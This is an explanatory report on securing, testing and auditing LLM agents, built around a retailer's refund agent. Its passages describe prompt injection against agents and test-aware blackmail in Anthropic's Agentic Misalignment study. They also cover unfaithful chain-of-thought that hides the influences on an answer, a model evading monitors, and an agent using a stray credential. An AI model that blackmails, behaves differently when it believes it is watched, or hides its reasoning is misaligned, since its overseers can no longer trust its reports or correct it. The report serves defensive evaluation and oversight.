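An agent secured this way completes fewer legitimate tasks. If a customer's card has expired and she asks for the money on her new one, the policy blocks the payment because the new card number comes from her message. If she writes that the parcel contained two kettles and the courier has already taken one back, the agent's plan has no step for that, because it was made before anyone read the message. An ordinary agent might adapt, but this one has to pass the case to staff. The retailer also has to write the policies and keep them up to date.

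*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends the design for companies that can't retrain their model, which includes any company that rents one. It also compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which cuts an agent off from systems it doesn't need. A sandboxed agent that may send email can still leak data in a plausible-looking email, whereas CaMeL checks the email's contents and where they came from. One of the paper's criticisms is that some Python features make it hard to prove in advance what a plan will do with the data. *CaMeLoT* tries to check this before the plan runs.

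The retailer may not need CaMeL. Its agent does one job, so a programmer can write the plan once, as in the fixed-step version of the refund agent, and add the rules about cards and amounts. CaMeL is better suited to an office assistant that gets a different request every time.

### Permission for one action at a time

Any of these designs works better with least privilege. The refund agent's payment login should be able to refund up to £100 to the original card and do nothing else. Its database account should be able to read orders but not change addresses or export lists. Least privilege is an old rule, but most of the companies in EMA's survey didn't follow it for new agents.

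Even carefully chosen fixed permissions are broad if they have to cover every customer. The agent serves 5,000 people a day, so its account must be able to open all their orders, even though the kettle request involves only one customer's. The retailer can instead authorise each action when it happens. When the message arrives, software outside the LLM issues a pass that opens only this customer's orders and expires after ten minutes. If planted text then leads the LLM to request somebody else's order, the order system rejects the request.

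David C passes on a rule for choosing those permissions from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Once the refund agent has read the customer's message, it may do only what she could do herself on the retailer's website, such as look at her own orders and ask for a refund. She couldn't approve the refund, so the agent can't either. Code outside the LLM has to check the order and approve the refund.

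The rule is harder to apply to an assistant like Copilot, which is useful largely because it combines outside emails with internal files. If it lost access to the files whenever it read an email from a stranger, many employees would doubt it was worth using. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in some contexts, and acknowledge that the assistant may then miss relevant information.

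Short-lived passes also limit the damage from theft. In the Drift case, Larsen and colleagues advised companies to set time limits on sessions so that compromised ones would end quickly. A thief who stole the refund agent's ten-minute pass would have access to one customer's orders for ten minutes at most. The system that issues the passes is a more valuable target, so it needs stronger protection than the agent.

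If calls are checked only one by one, fifty fraudulent refunds of £90 would each pass. A limit on total spending can catch them, and giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to find out which agent paid them.

### Can anyone solve the problem completely?

David C thinks it's "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He describes LLMs as "inherently confusable" because mixing instructions and data is part of how they work. Companies should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and be wary of any product that claims to stop them. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved.

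In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 as a browser agent, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That is a remarkable improvement. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, attacks could succeed in about 2% of scenarios and still fail in all 129 by chance. In Gray Swan's broader test, attacks on the same model succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. It is also hard to see how any number of failed attacks could prove that the next one will fail.

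A better argument for optimism is that a company may not need an LLM that resists every attack. SQL injection became rare because programmers changed the software around the database, without making the database itself recognise malicious input. CaMeL applies the same idea to agents. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft has developed an approach called FIDES that controls the flow of information to prevent indirect injection deterministically, by fixed rules rather than probability. If the rules are right and cover every way out of the system, an attacker can't get around them by rewording a message.

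This argument seems correct, and David C also recommends safeguards that don't rely on an LLM. But the rules can protect only decisions that don't depend on the untrusted text. The retailer can guarantee which card gets the money and how much, but not that the agent will judge correctly whether a lid that "came in two bits" was damaged, because the only evidence is the customer's message.

How much this matters depends on what the judgement controls. If the refund agent can pay only the order price, up to £100, to the original card, an attacker can keep the kettle and get back no more than he spent. Shops have always lost some money that way. An agent that can open every customer's record and email anyone could do much more harm, and on David C's test the retailer shouldn't run it.

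## How can a company show in advance that an agent will behave correctly?

The evidence a company needs depends on what it wants to show. The retailer could claim that its refund agent did well on a set of test requests, that fewer than one live request in 10,000 will go wrong, or that the agent cannot refund more than £100. People often mistakenly support one of these claims with evidence for another.

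If a retailer's agent handles 1,980 of 2,000 test requests correctly, the retailer has shown a 1% failure rate on those requests only. To estimate the failure rate in live use from this result, the test requests must be a fair sample of what customers send, and the agent that serves customers must be the same one that was tested.

No number of test conversations can prove that the agent *cannot* refund £900, because the next one might go differently. The evidence has to come from outside the LLM. An engineer reads the cap in the payment system, tries a refund of £100.01, and checks that the agent can't reach any other login that issues refunds. The cap is ordinary code, so a few tests of it are enough. People are likely to skimp on the search for other logins, but PocketOS lost its database because its agent found a credential in an unrelated file.

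### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the agent fails on a share $p$ of requests. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians conventionally ask how high $p$ could be before a clean result had less than a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

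| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 5,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every two days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 20 days |

These are the highest failure rates consistent with the tests, and the true rate may be much lower. But a retailer that wants to promise fewer than one failure in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and even then it might see a failure every two days. A single failure in testing raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the retailer would need about 47,000 runs to make the same promise.

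Whether one failure every two days is acceptable depends on the failure. A wrong £45 refund costs little, but an email containing another customer's address may breach data protection law. *Evaluating Emerging AI Systems in Financial Services* (Goel, 2026) reports a similar view from heads of model risk at large financial firms, who attended a workshop in April 2026 that the Alan Turing Institute organised with the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator. They thought that the amount of testing should depend on the worst case, and that even a 5% error rate could be huge in some settings.

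The tests must also be independent. Running 300 requests a hundred times each gives 30,000 runs but not 30,000 independent tests, because agents' failures tend to cluster in particular tasks, as the Princeton and METR results showed. If the agent always fails on one kind of order that makes up 0.5% of requests, there is a 22% chance that the 300 requests include none of that kind, and then repeating them would not reveal the failure.

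### When the bound stops applying

The bound applies only to the agent and the population of requests that were tested. The refund agent might, for example, fail on every order with two delivery addresses. If only one request in 50,000 involves such an order, a test of 30,000 random requests would more likely than not contain none. In December, when people send presents to each other's houses, the share might rise to one in a hundred. The agent would then get 50 requests a day wrong, although nobody had changed it.

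When a company changes the agent's model, it has to start counting clean runs again from zero. Adding a tool has a similar effect. If the marketing department gives the agent a tool for issuing vouchers, no earlier test covers the runs in which it could issue one.

Test requests are also usually tidier than real ones. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, raised this problem with firms in October 2025. The Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) warns that firms often test AI models on clean, well-curated data and then use them in "noisy, adversarial, or dynamic environments", which makes the test results too optimistic. The slides cover AI in banking generally, but the warning also applies to refunds. An employee who makes up 500 test messages about cracked kettles will probably write in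 complete sentences and include an order number, which real customers may not do.

The bound gives no protection against a deliberate attacker, because it assumes that requests arrive more or less at random. If one possible message in ten million makes the agent pay for an undamaged kettle, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every day. The cap on the payment login holds for both random and hostile messages, which is a good reason to rely as much as possible on claims about what the agent cannot do, rather than claims about how often it fails.

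### Four ways to test an agent

The cheapest method is simulation. The retailer builds a copy of its order system with invented customers and a payment tool that records calls without moving money. A second LLM plays the customer, with instructions such as "your kettle is fine but you want your money back". This makes 30,000 runs affordable, and testers can include far more rare cases than would turn up by chance. They must then weight the results, because the raw failure rate from a test with 20% two-address orders is a poor estimate of the average failure rate. The weakness is that the simulated customers behave like an LLM.

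Testers can also inject faults, as the Princeton team did in its robustness tests. For example, a tester might make the courier's record contradict the order. A payment that goes through without a confirmation deserves careful testing, because an agent that retries it may pay twice.

Running the agent alongside staff, often called shadow mode, solves the problem of unrealistic requests. The agent receives the real messages and produces a decision, but a clerk handles the case and the agent's payment call is not executed. At 5,000 requests a day, the retailer would have 30,000 comparisons within a week. A mismatch doesn't prove that the agent was wrong, since clerks also make mistakes. Shadow mode also can't test a long conversation, because the customer replies to the clerk, not the agent.

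A staged release tests whole conversations. The agent might handle 1% of requests at first, with a £20 cap, and then more as results come in. Goel mentions this approach, in which a company starts with tight restrictions and relaxes them as its confidence grows. A staged release catches common faults before they reach many people, but it is slow to reveal rare ones. At 50 requests a day, the agent would take 600 days to handle 30,000 requests.

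Finance specialists at the workshop seem to have little faith in any one of these methods. In a live poll, the audience of over 30 people chose failures that appear only in live, interconnected systems as the most underestimated risk. They rated stress tests and adversarial tests as more informative about agents than benchmarks or sandboxes. A panel of current and former heads of model risk called brute-force testing of each use impractical for agents, but participants in another session saw no practical alternative for models whose workings they couldn't inspect. Both views can be right, because an office assistant can get an almost unlimited range of requests, while the refund agent does one narrow job that a company can test tens of thousands of times.

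### Who marks the tests?

Marking 30,000 runs by hand would take 500 hours at a minute each. Code can do part of the marking by comparing the final state of the order system with the correct one, so a payment of £450 instead of £45 is easy to catch. But code can't determine whether an email was misleading, or whether "came in two bits" meant damage, so companies often use another LLM as the grader.

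The best-known measurements of LLM graders come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023). GPT-4 agreed with human judges on more than 80% of choices between two chatbots' answers, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when the two answers were swapped. It also misgraded 14 out of 20 comparisons of answers to maths problems, but only three when it was given a reference answer. GPT-4 is a very old model by now, and current graders are surely better. Reference answers should still help, because it is easier for a grader to check against the correct refund than to work it out.

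Goel reports that the panel considered LLM graders acceptable for tasks such as judging a summary, but much less suitable for agents, where the grader has to assess decisions and logic. Others at the workshop doubted that people were a much better standard. Human graders often disagree unless they have detailed rules and lists of edge cases, and an LLM that follows the same written rules might be easier to audit.

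When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can raise many more false alarms than it finds real failures. Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 requests and the grader wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In 30,000 runs there will be about three real failures and 300 false alarms, and a person has to read every flagged run. Missed failures also weaken the bound. If the grader catches only a share $s$ of failures, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, so with a grader that misses one failure in five, the retailer needs 37,500 clean runs instead of 30,000. The retailer can estimate $s$ by adding known failures to the runs and counting how many the grader catches.

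### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that an agent behaves in a test as it would in live use. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. Anthropic placed its models in a fictional firm, with access to emails showing that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

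The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so some of the difference may have another cause. Blackmail is also very different from handling refunds. Still, a gap that large means a good result in an obviously artificial test deserves less weight than the same result on real traffic. A refund test is obviously artificial if every customer is called Jane Doe and every order number ends in 000. Shadow mode is better in this respect because it uses real messages, and nothing in the text needs to differ from live service.

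### Do companies trust their own tests?

In August 2026, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that they let some changes to live systems go through on automated test results alone, or were building towards that within a year, down from 75% in July. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports both figures from VentureBeat surveys. The drop could reflect a large loss of confidence among companies in a month, but does not prove it.

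The question was narrower than the headline because it covered only releasing code and system changes without human review. It combined companies that already do this (32%) with those that only plan to (24%). The first group allowed this only for specific low-risk agents or changes. A respondent who would never let an agent handle payments could still have answered yes.

The sample is a bigger problem. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked for organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nine percentage points either way. But VentureBeat's respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July and August groups were different people. More of the August group had the final say over purchases. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so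 their greater presence in the August group does not by itself explain the fall.

The survey is weak evidence of a trend. The share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, and companies rarely change their software that fast. It seems more likely that the two groups differed in ways that job titles don't capture. If so, the fall from 75% to 56% may partly reflect the same difference.

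The survey also found that, among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported at least one agent or LLM feature in the past year that had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The figure counts respondents rather than tests, so a company with 50 agents would be included after a single failure. It still shows that such failures are common among organisations that test.

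### How banks validate models

Banks have more practice than most companies at proving that a mathematical model works, because a bad one can cost them a lot of money. In April 2026 the three main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on how to do this. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes three parts of validation: experts examine whether the design makes sense, compare the model's output with what later happened, and keep monitoring the model in use. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", or criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change.

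For a credit-scoring model this works quite well. A validator can read which facts about a borrower go into the score, and a year later the bank can see who defaulted. The refund agent is harder at every step:

- Nobody can read a refund policy out of an LLM's numbers. Some techniques try to explain a model by ranking the inputs that influenced it most, but the PRA's slides warn that these rankings can mislead when inputs are related to one another, as they usually are.
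- The retailer may never learn the true outcome, because no record exists of whether the lid was really cracked.
- The slides suggest that a check every six months may be too rare for models that change. In six months the refund agent would handle about 900,000 requests.
- The model provider may keep the details of the model to itself, which can leave the company to test only what goes in and what comes out.

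US regulators decided not to address this yet. A footnote in the guidance calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and puts them outside its scope, though banks should still use their own risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based software, so if a bank copied the fixed-step refund agent, neither the code nor the LLM would be covered. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced the change to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that confirms that ignoring the guidance will not by itself bring criticism from supervisors. The bulletin also said that a request for information covering agents would follow.

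American Banker (2026) complained that this left bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. By October, however, regulators were asking banks how they limit, monitor and shut down agents, according to people quoted in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for judging AI, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says the framework encourages tests for hostile inputs and for different behaviour on similar prompts. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), says that validation at a single point in time may not be enough if a system's behaviour changes with new models or prompts. The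 framework guides examiners' questions, but it creates no new requirements for banks and sets no failure rate that they have to meet.

British firms reached much the same view of validation. At three roundtables the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025, several participants said that traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as agents spread (Bank of England, 2026). They wanted to focus less on how a model turns inputs into outputs and more on testing, monitoring and limiting what the whole system does. Most saw no need yet for detailed AI rules, and several found the existing British principles pragmatic. These are opinions from firms that naturally prefer flexible rules, though on validation they were admitting a weakness in their own methods.

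In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an industry and research group recommended testing both the complete system and its separate parts, because a supplier can update one part without the others. They also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate an LLM's output from the fixed software that acts on it, and thought the technology for these was increasingly well established. So the claim that companies already have the tools to support is the one about what an agent cannot do.

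### Independent assurance

A company that tests its own agent has reasons to stop early. The project is late, the results look good, and whoever finds a problem has to explain the delay. One remedy is to have an outsider examine the evidence. EthicAI, a British assurance firm, tells the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to Consultation* that it sees a gap between what organisations attest and what their evidence supports. EthicAI sells assessments, so it would benefit from more demand for them, but it also criticises certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers a company's management system and doesn't establish that human oversight of any particular model works. The retailer could hold one honestly and still have a refund agent whose login has no limit on refunds.

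EthicAI proposes that assessors examine each use of AI and base every conclusion on evidence that a supervisor can inspect. It warns that a certificate can become "a potentially stale label" once an agent's work no longer matches what the assessor saw. A yearly audit would have this problem if the agent's model changed every few months.

The more basic objection is that assessors have no agreed pass mark. In the workshop poll, participants expected firms, regulators and academics to disagree most about what counts as enough evidence. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same 3,000 clean runs are enough, and a company that pays for its own assessment can choose the more lenient assessor. EthicAI itself says that few people have the skills to judge whether there is enough evidence for a particular system. An outsider is still likely to ask questions that the developers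 have stopped asking, such as where the test requests came from.

### Safety cases

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and rail write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI developers do the same. They were concerned with catastrophes, but two of their arguments also apply to a shop: that the system is unable to do the harm, and that the controls around it would prevent the harm even if it tried.

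For the refund agent, the top claim might be that errors and fraud will cost the retailer no more than £1,000 a day. The argument under it could run as follows:

1. The agent cannot pay more than £100 at a time or pay any card but the original one. The evidence is the payment system's settings, an engineer's tests of them, and a list of every credential the agent can reach.
2. Fewer than one ordinary request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment. The evidence is 3,000 clean runs in shadow mode, with known failures mixed in to check the grader. At worst that is five payments a day, or £500.
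3. Monitoring will detect a change in the kinds of request before it does much harm.

Writing this out shows, as no test score would, that neither the tests nor the cap on each payment limits the total paid. An agent that paid £100 on all 5,000 requests would lose the retailer £500,000 in a day, so the payment account also needs a daily limit.

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them set out to show that the system is safe, and usually conclude that it is. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger, and that the people preparing the Nimrod's had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for so long. A retailer whose agent has run for a year without a known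 incident could easily make the same assumption.

The retailer can address this by giving its safety case to someone whose job is to refute it. One participant in the Turing workshop described a validator's job as trying to break the model, and the same approach works on a safety case. The critic would look for a forgotten credential, a type of order missing from the 3,000 runs, or a reason fraudsters would behave differently from last year's customers. This person needs the authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the review will improve the written argument but leave the agent roughly unchanged.

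## Can a company reconstruct what its agent did and why?

With good records, a company can usually reconstruct what its agent did. It can establish on whose authority the agent acted only if it gave the agent its own identity beforehand and recorded who delegated the task. The reason for an action is the hardest to establish, because nobody can read it from an LLM's internal numbers, and the explanation in the LLM's output may leave out what influenced the action.

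If £900 is missing from the retailer's refund account, an auditor has to find the payment. If the clerks blame the agent, she has to find out who or what was using the login. If a customer complains that her neighbour got a refund for a cracked lid and she didn't, the auditor needs the reason for both decisions.

### A record of one refund

An audit trail is a record from which someone else can reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and with what information. For the payment step of the kettle refund, the retailer's entry might look like this:

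| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 10:42:07 | When did this happen, and what came before it? |
| Agent identity | Refund agent 2, run 3,112 | Which agent acted? |
| Delegating person | Head of customer service, under refund policy 7 | On whose authority? |
| Model and prompt version | The model's exact version name; instructions version 31 | Which version of the agent was it, and had anyone tested it? |
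| Inputs read | Customer's message; order record (one kettle, £45, delivered 2 October) | What information did the agent have? |
| Tool call and arguments | Refund £45 on order 40718 to the original card | What did the agent try to do? |
| Policy check | Passed: within 30 days, no more than £100, no earlier refund | Did the rules allow it? |
| Approval | None needed up to £100 | Did a person agree to it? |
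| Result | Payment system confirmed £45 at 10:42:09 | What actually happened? |

The result should come from the payment system, not from the LLM's output, which can be wrong. For example, an LLM's output was wrong about whether Jason Lemkin's database could be restored.

The log has no field headed "reason", but the policy check often contains one. If the fixed-step version of the agent turns down a customer because delivery was 34 days ago, code made that decision, so the log can hold the exact rule. The retailer needs an entry for every refusal as well as every payment, because a log of payments alone would leave out the customers who were refused, and they are the most likely to complain.

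Larger jobs generate more information to record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists tool calls and their results, as well as messages between agents, requests for human approval, intermediate files, support tickets and snapshots of system state.

Few companies could produce all this quickly. Only 12.5% of Salt's respondents could consistently trace all their agents' actions, and more than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent had done the day before, according to ITPro. In EMA's survey, just over 46% could not easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days, Infosecurity Magazine reports. EMA's result looks better partly because EMA asked an easier question, about a single agent, while Salt's 12.5% covers all of a company's agents and the other teams' tools they pass through.

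Most of the respondents were probably guessing, since people seldom reconstruct a day's work unless something has gone wrong. The retailer can check for itself by picking a random refund from last month and timing how long someone takes to fill in the nine fields.

### On whose authority?

If an agent shares a login with forty customer service clerks, the payment system records all their refunds under "customer-service". An auditor can't tell from those records whether the agent or a clerk paid out a £900 refund. She might be able to tell from the agent's own log, if it is complete, but a clerk who wanted to steal £900 would know that the agent could be blamed.

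In EMA's survey, 54.5% of respondents said their organisation required a unique identity for every agent and enforced this. Another 32.2% said it was required but not consistently enforced, and 3% said their agents shared or inherited credentials from user or service accounts. The last figure may be too low. ITPro also cites a survey for Aembit, which sells access controls for software, in which just over half of organisations said agents at least occasionally inherited access meant for humans or other systems. In the same survey, 68% could not accurately tell their agents' activity from people's.

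Giving each agent its own identity shows only which agent acted. The agent has no authority of its own, so the record must also name the person who delegated the task, the limits that person set and the date the delegation ends. This is harder when one agent calls another. If a marketing agent asks the refund agent to compensate everyone whose parcel came late, and the log names only the refund agent, the auditor will look in the refund policy for a rule that explains the payments and won't find one. To avoid this, the software can attach the original instruction's ID number to every later step, whichever agent carries it out.

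The ten-minute passes that limit what an attacker can reach also help with audits. The software that issues each pass can record whose order the pass opened, for which agent and under which policy. This gives the auditor a record, kept outside the agent, of what the agent was allowed to do. But a credential in a log does not prove who used it. The thieves who stole Drift's tokens could act under Drift's name, and their log entries would look like the agent's own work until somebody noticed that the requests were odd.

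### Hash chains and tampering

An auditor will also want to know whether anyone at the company has edited the log. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text that gives the same string.

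In a hash-chained log, each row contains the hash of the row before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls on a separate machine, calculates each row's hash with a standard function called SHA-256:

$$h_n = \text{SHA-256}(h_{n-1},\ n,\ r_n)$$

Here $n$ is the row's number, $r_n$ is the content of the row and $h_{n-1}$ is the hash of the previous row.

Suppose an employee wants to hide an overpayment by changing £450 to £45 in row 3,112. When the auditor's software recalculates that row's hash, the result won't match the stored one. If the employee also replaces the stored hash, it won't match the copy in row 3,113, so he has to update that row and every row after it. Deleting a row from the middle leaves a gap in the row numbers.

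Someone with full control of the database can still recalculate the whole chain. To detect this, the retailer has to regularly save the latest hash somewhere its own staff can't alter it. If it does so every hour, rewriting any entry more than an hour old will produce a hash that doesn't match the saved one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes saving the hashes on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. *aiAuthZ* describes a simpler option, storage that is locked against changes. Without an outside copy, the auditor still has to trust whoever runs the log.

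A hash chain can also be intact when the records in it are incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The number of cases is small, but the result is expected, because an action that was never logged doesn't change any of the hashes.

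It is therefore easier to prove that an agent exceeded its authority than to prove that it didn't. One authentic record of a £900 refund is enough to prove that it did, provided the retailer also has a complete list of the permissions it granted. To support the claim that the agent never exceeded its authority in March, the retailer needs independent records in which any such refund would have appeared, such as those of the payment system. The retailer could compare the agent's log with the payment system's list of refunds every night. If the list has 4,212 refunds and the log has 4,211, someone should look for the missing one that same night.

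### The files missing from Copilot's log

When Microsoft 365 Copilot reads a file to answer an employee's question, the audit log is supposed to show which file it read. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that the log sometimes omitted the file, and that a user could cause this by wording a request in a certain way. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how he found the problem by chance while testing one of his company's products.

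*AI assistant* (heise online) describes an empty log entry, while *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that the entry lacked the file's name. The log probably still showed that somebody had used Copilot, but not what Copilot had read. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential files without leaving a trace of which ones.

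Microsoft classified the flaw as important and fixed it in August. It told Korman that it would not issue a public vulnerability notice, because the fix was automatic, and that it had no plans to tell customers about the problem. This is reasonable for entries logged after the fix, but a customer who relied on the log for an investigation in June needed to know that it might be incomplete, and could not have found out from the log. Zenity's chief technology officer had reported the same flaw a year earlier, according to Pistachio.

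A hash chain would not have helped, because nobody had altered the entries. Logs can also go missing through a customer's own mistake. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS, warns that Copilot's audit activity disappears silently if a company's subscription to one of Microsoft's log feeds lapses. A simple precaution is to make a known request every morning and check that it appears in the log with the right file or order number.

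### Reading a run again and running it again

If the retailer has stored the whole trajectory (every input, output and tool call, in order), an engineer can reread it at any time. But she often can't make the agent do the same thing again, because of random sampling, changes in server load and live data. She can feed the LLM the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools, but this only keeps the data the same. The provider may also have replaced the model since the original run.

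She can replay the ordinary code exactly. Given the same order and the same version of the rules, the policy check will return the same result in June as it did in March.

Rerunning the LLM once proves very little, but rerunning it a hundred times can be informative if the same model is still available. Suppose the agent refused a refund for a lid that "came in two bits". The engineer switches off the payment tool and gives the model the stored text 100 times. If it refuses 40 times, the original decision was largely a matter of chance and the customer was unlucky. If it never refuses, either the refusal was a rare event, with a probability below about 3%, or something has changed since.

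She can then replace "came in two bits" with "was cracked" and run it another 100 times. If refusals fall from 40 to 5, the wording very probably contributed to the decision. This method is slow, and it works only for causes she thinks of testing. It also requires the exact text the LLM received, including the instructions in force that day. But it gives the most direct evidence of why the agent decided as it did, among the methods available to a company that rents its model.

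### Can the agent explain itself?

Reading the agent's reasoning would be a much easier way to find out why it acted. Many current models generate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer, and it often looks like an explanation. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it includes the things that influenced the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint pointing to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. When training had rewarded models for exploiting such hints, the rate was below 2%.

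Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed in a particular wrong answer, and another was that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not clearly acknowledge hints more often. Since each question ran only once without a hint, a few of the switches may have been due to chance.

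Models acknowledged some influences much more often than others:

| Hint | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

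The two lowest rates are for the kind of pressure customers put on a refund agent. "You already agreed to this last week" resembles the first hint, and "your manager told me I'd get my money back" is fairly close to the second. If such a sentence led the agent to pay, its reasoning might well mention only the cracked lid.

These percentages depend heavily on how acknowledgement is judged. The figures above are based on Claude Sonnet 4's judgements. A second method, which searched for key phrases and gave unclear cases to a panel of three other LLMs, found acknowledgement in 82.6% of cases. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice that of Chen and colleagues. Young gives three likely reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader standard, and the company serving the model may have updated it. Young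 set the temperature to zero and used a fixed seed, but still could not be sure of testing the same model. An auditor trying to rerun an old refund faces the same problem.

The retailer should keep the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer. In a rougher count based on key words, about 87.5% of the reasoning passages mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks that models suppress the acknowledgement. Part of the gap may also arise because final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and nobody had asked the models to list what influenced them. Either way, the email telling a customer why she didn't get a refund is poor evidence of what determined the decision. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, so the auditor can't read the reasoning itself.

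The problem also occurs without such artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions. Models sometimes gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supported it with a different argument each time, which is one sign of unfaithful reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

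It may be getting harder to learn anything from the reasoning of the newest models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

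These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, so they are not evidence that Astra conceals anything while handling a refund. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning. It also reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol did, and that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. But better behaviour does not make an agent's reasoning readable, and an auditor needs readable reasoning when the agent misbehaves. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

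Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can do more computation without writing out its reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that several outside safety researchers were less concerned about Astra's own reasoning than about other developers following its example and taking the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

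Written reasoning is still worth storing, if only for the leads it provides. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that it can be useful for monitoring without being fully faithful, because it still correlates with behaviour that matters for safety. If the reasoning behind a wrong payment includes "the customer says a manager approved this", the engineer can delete that claim from the stored text and rerun the agent to see whether it still pays. But the claim may have influenced the agent even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. The retailer should therefore not present such text to a customer or a court as the reason for a decision.

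### What the rules require

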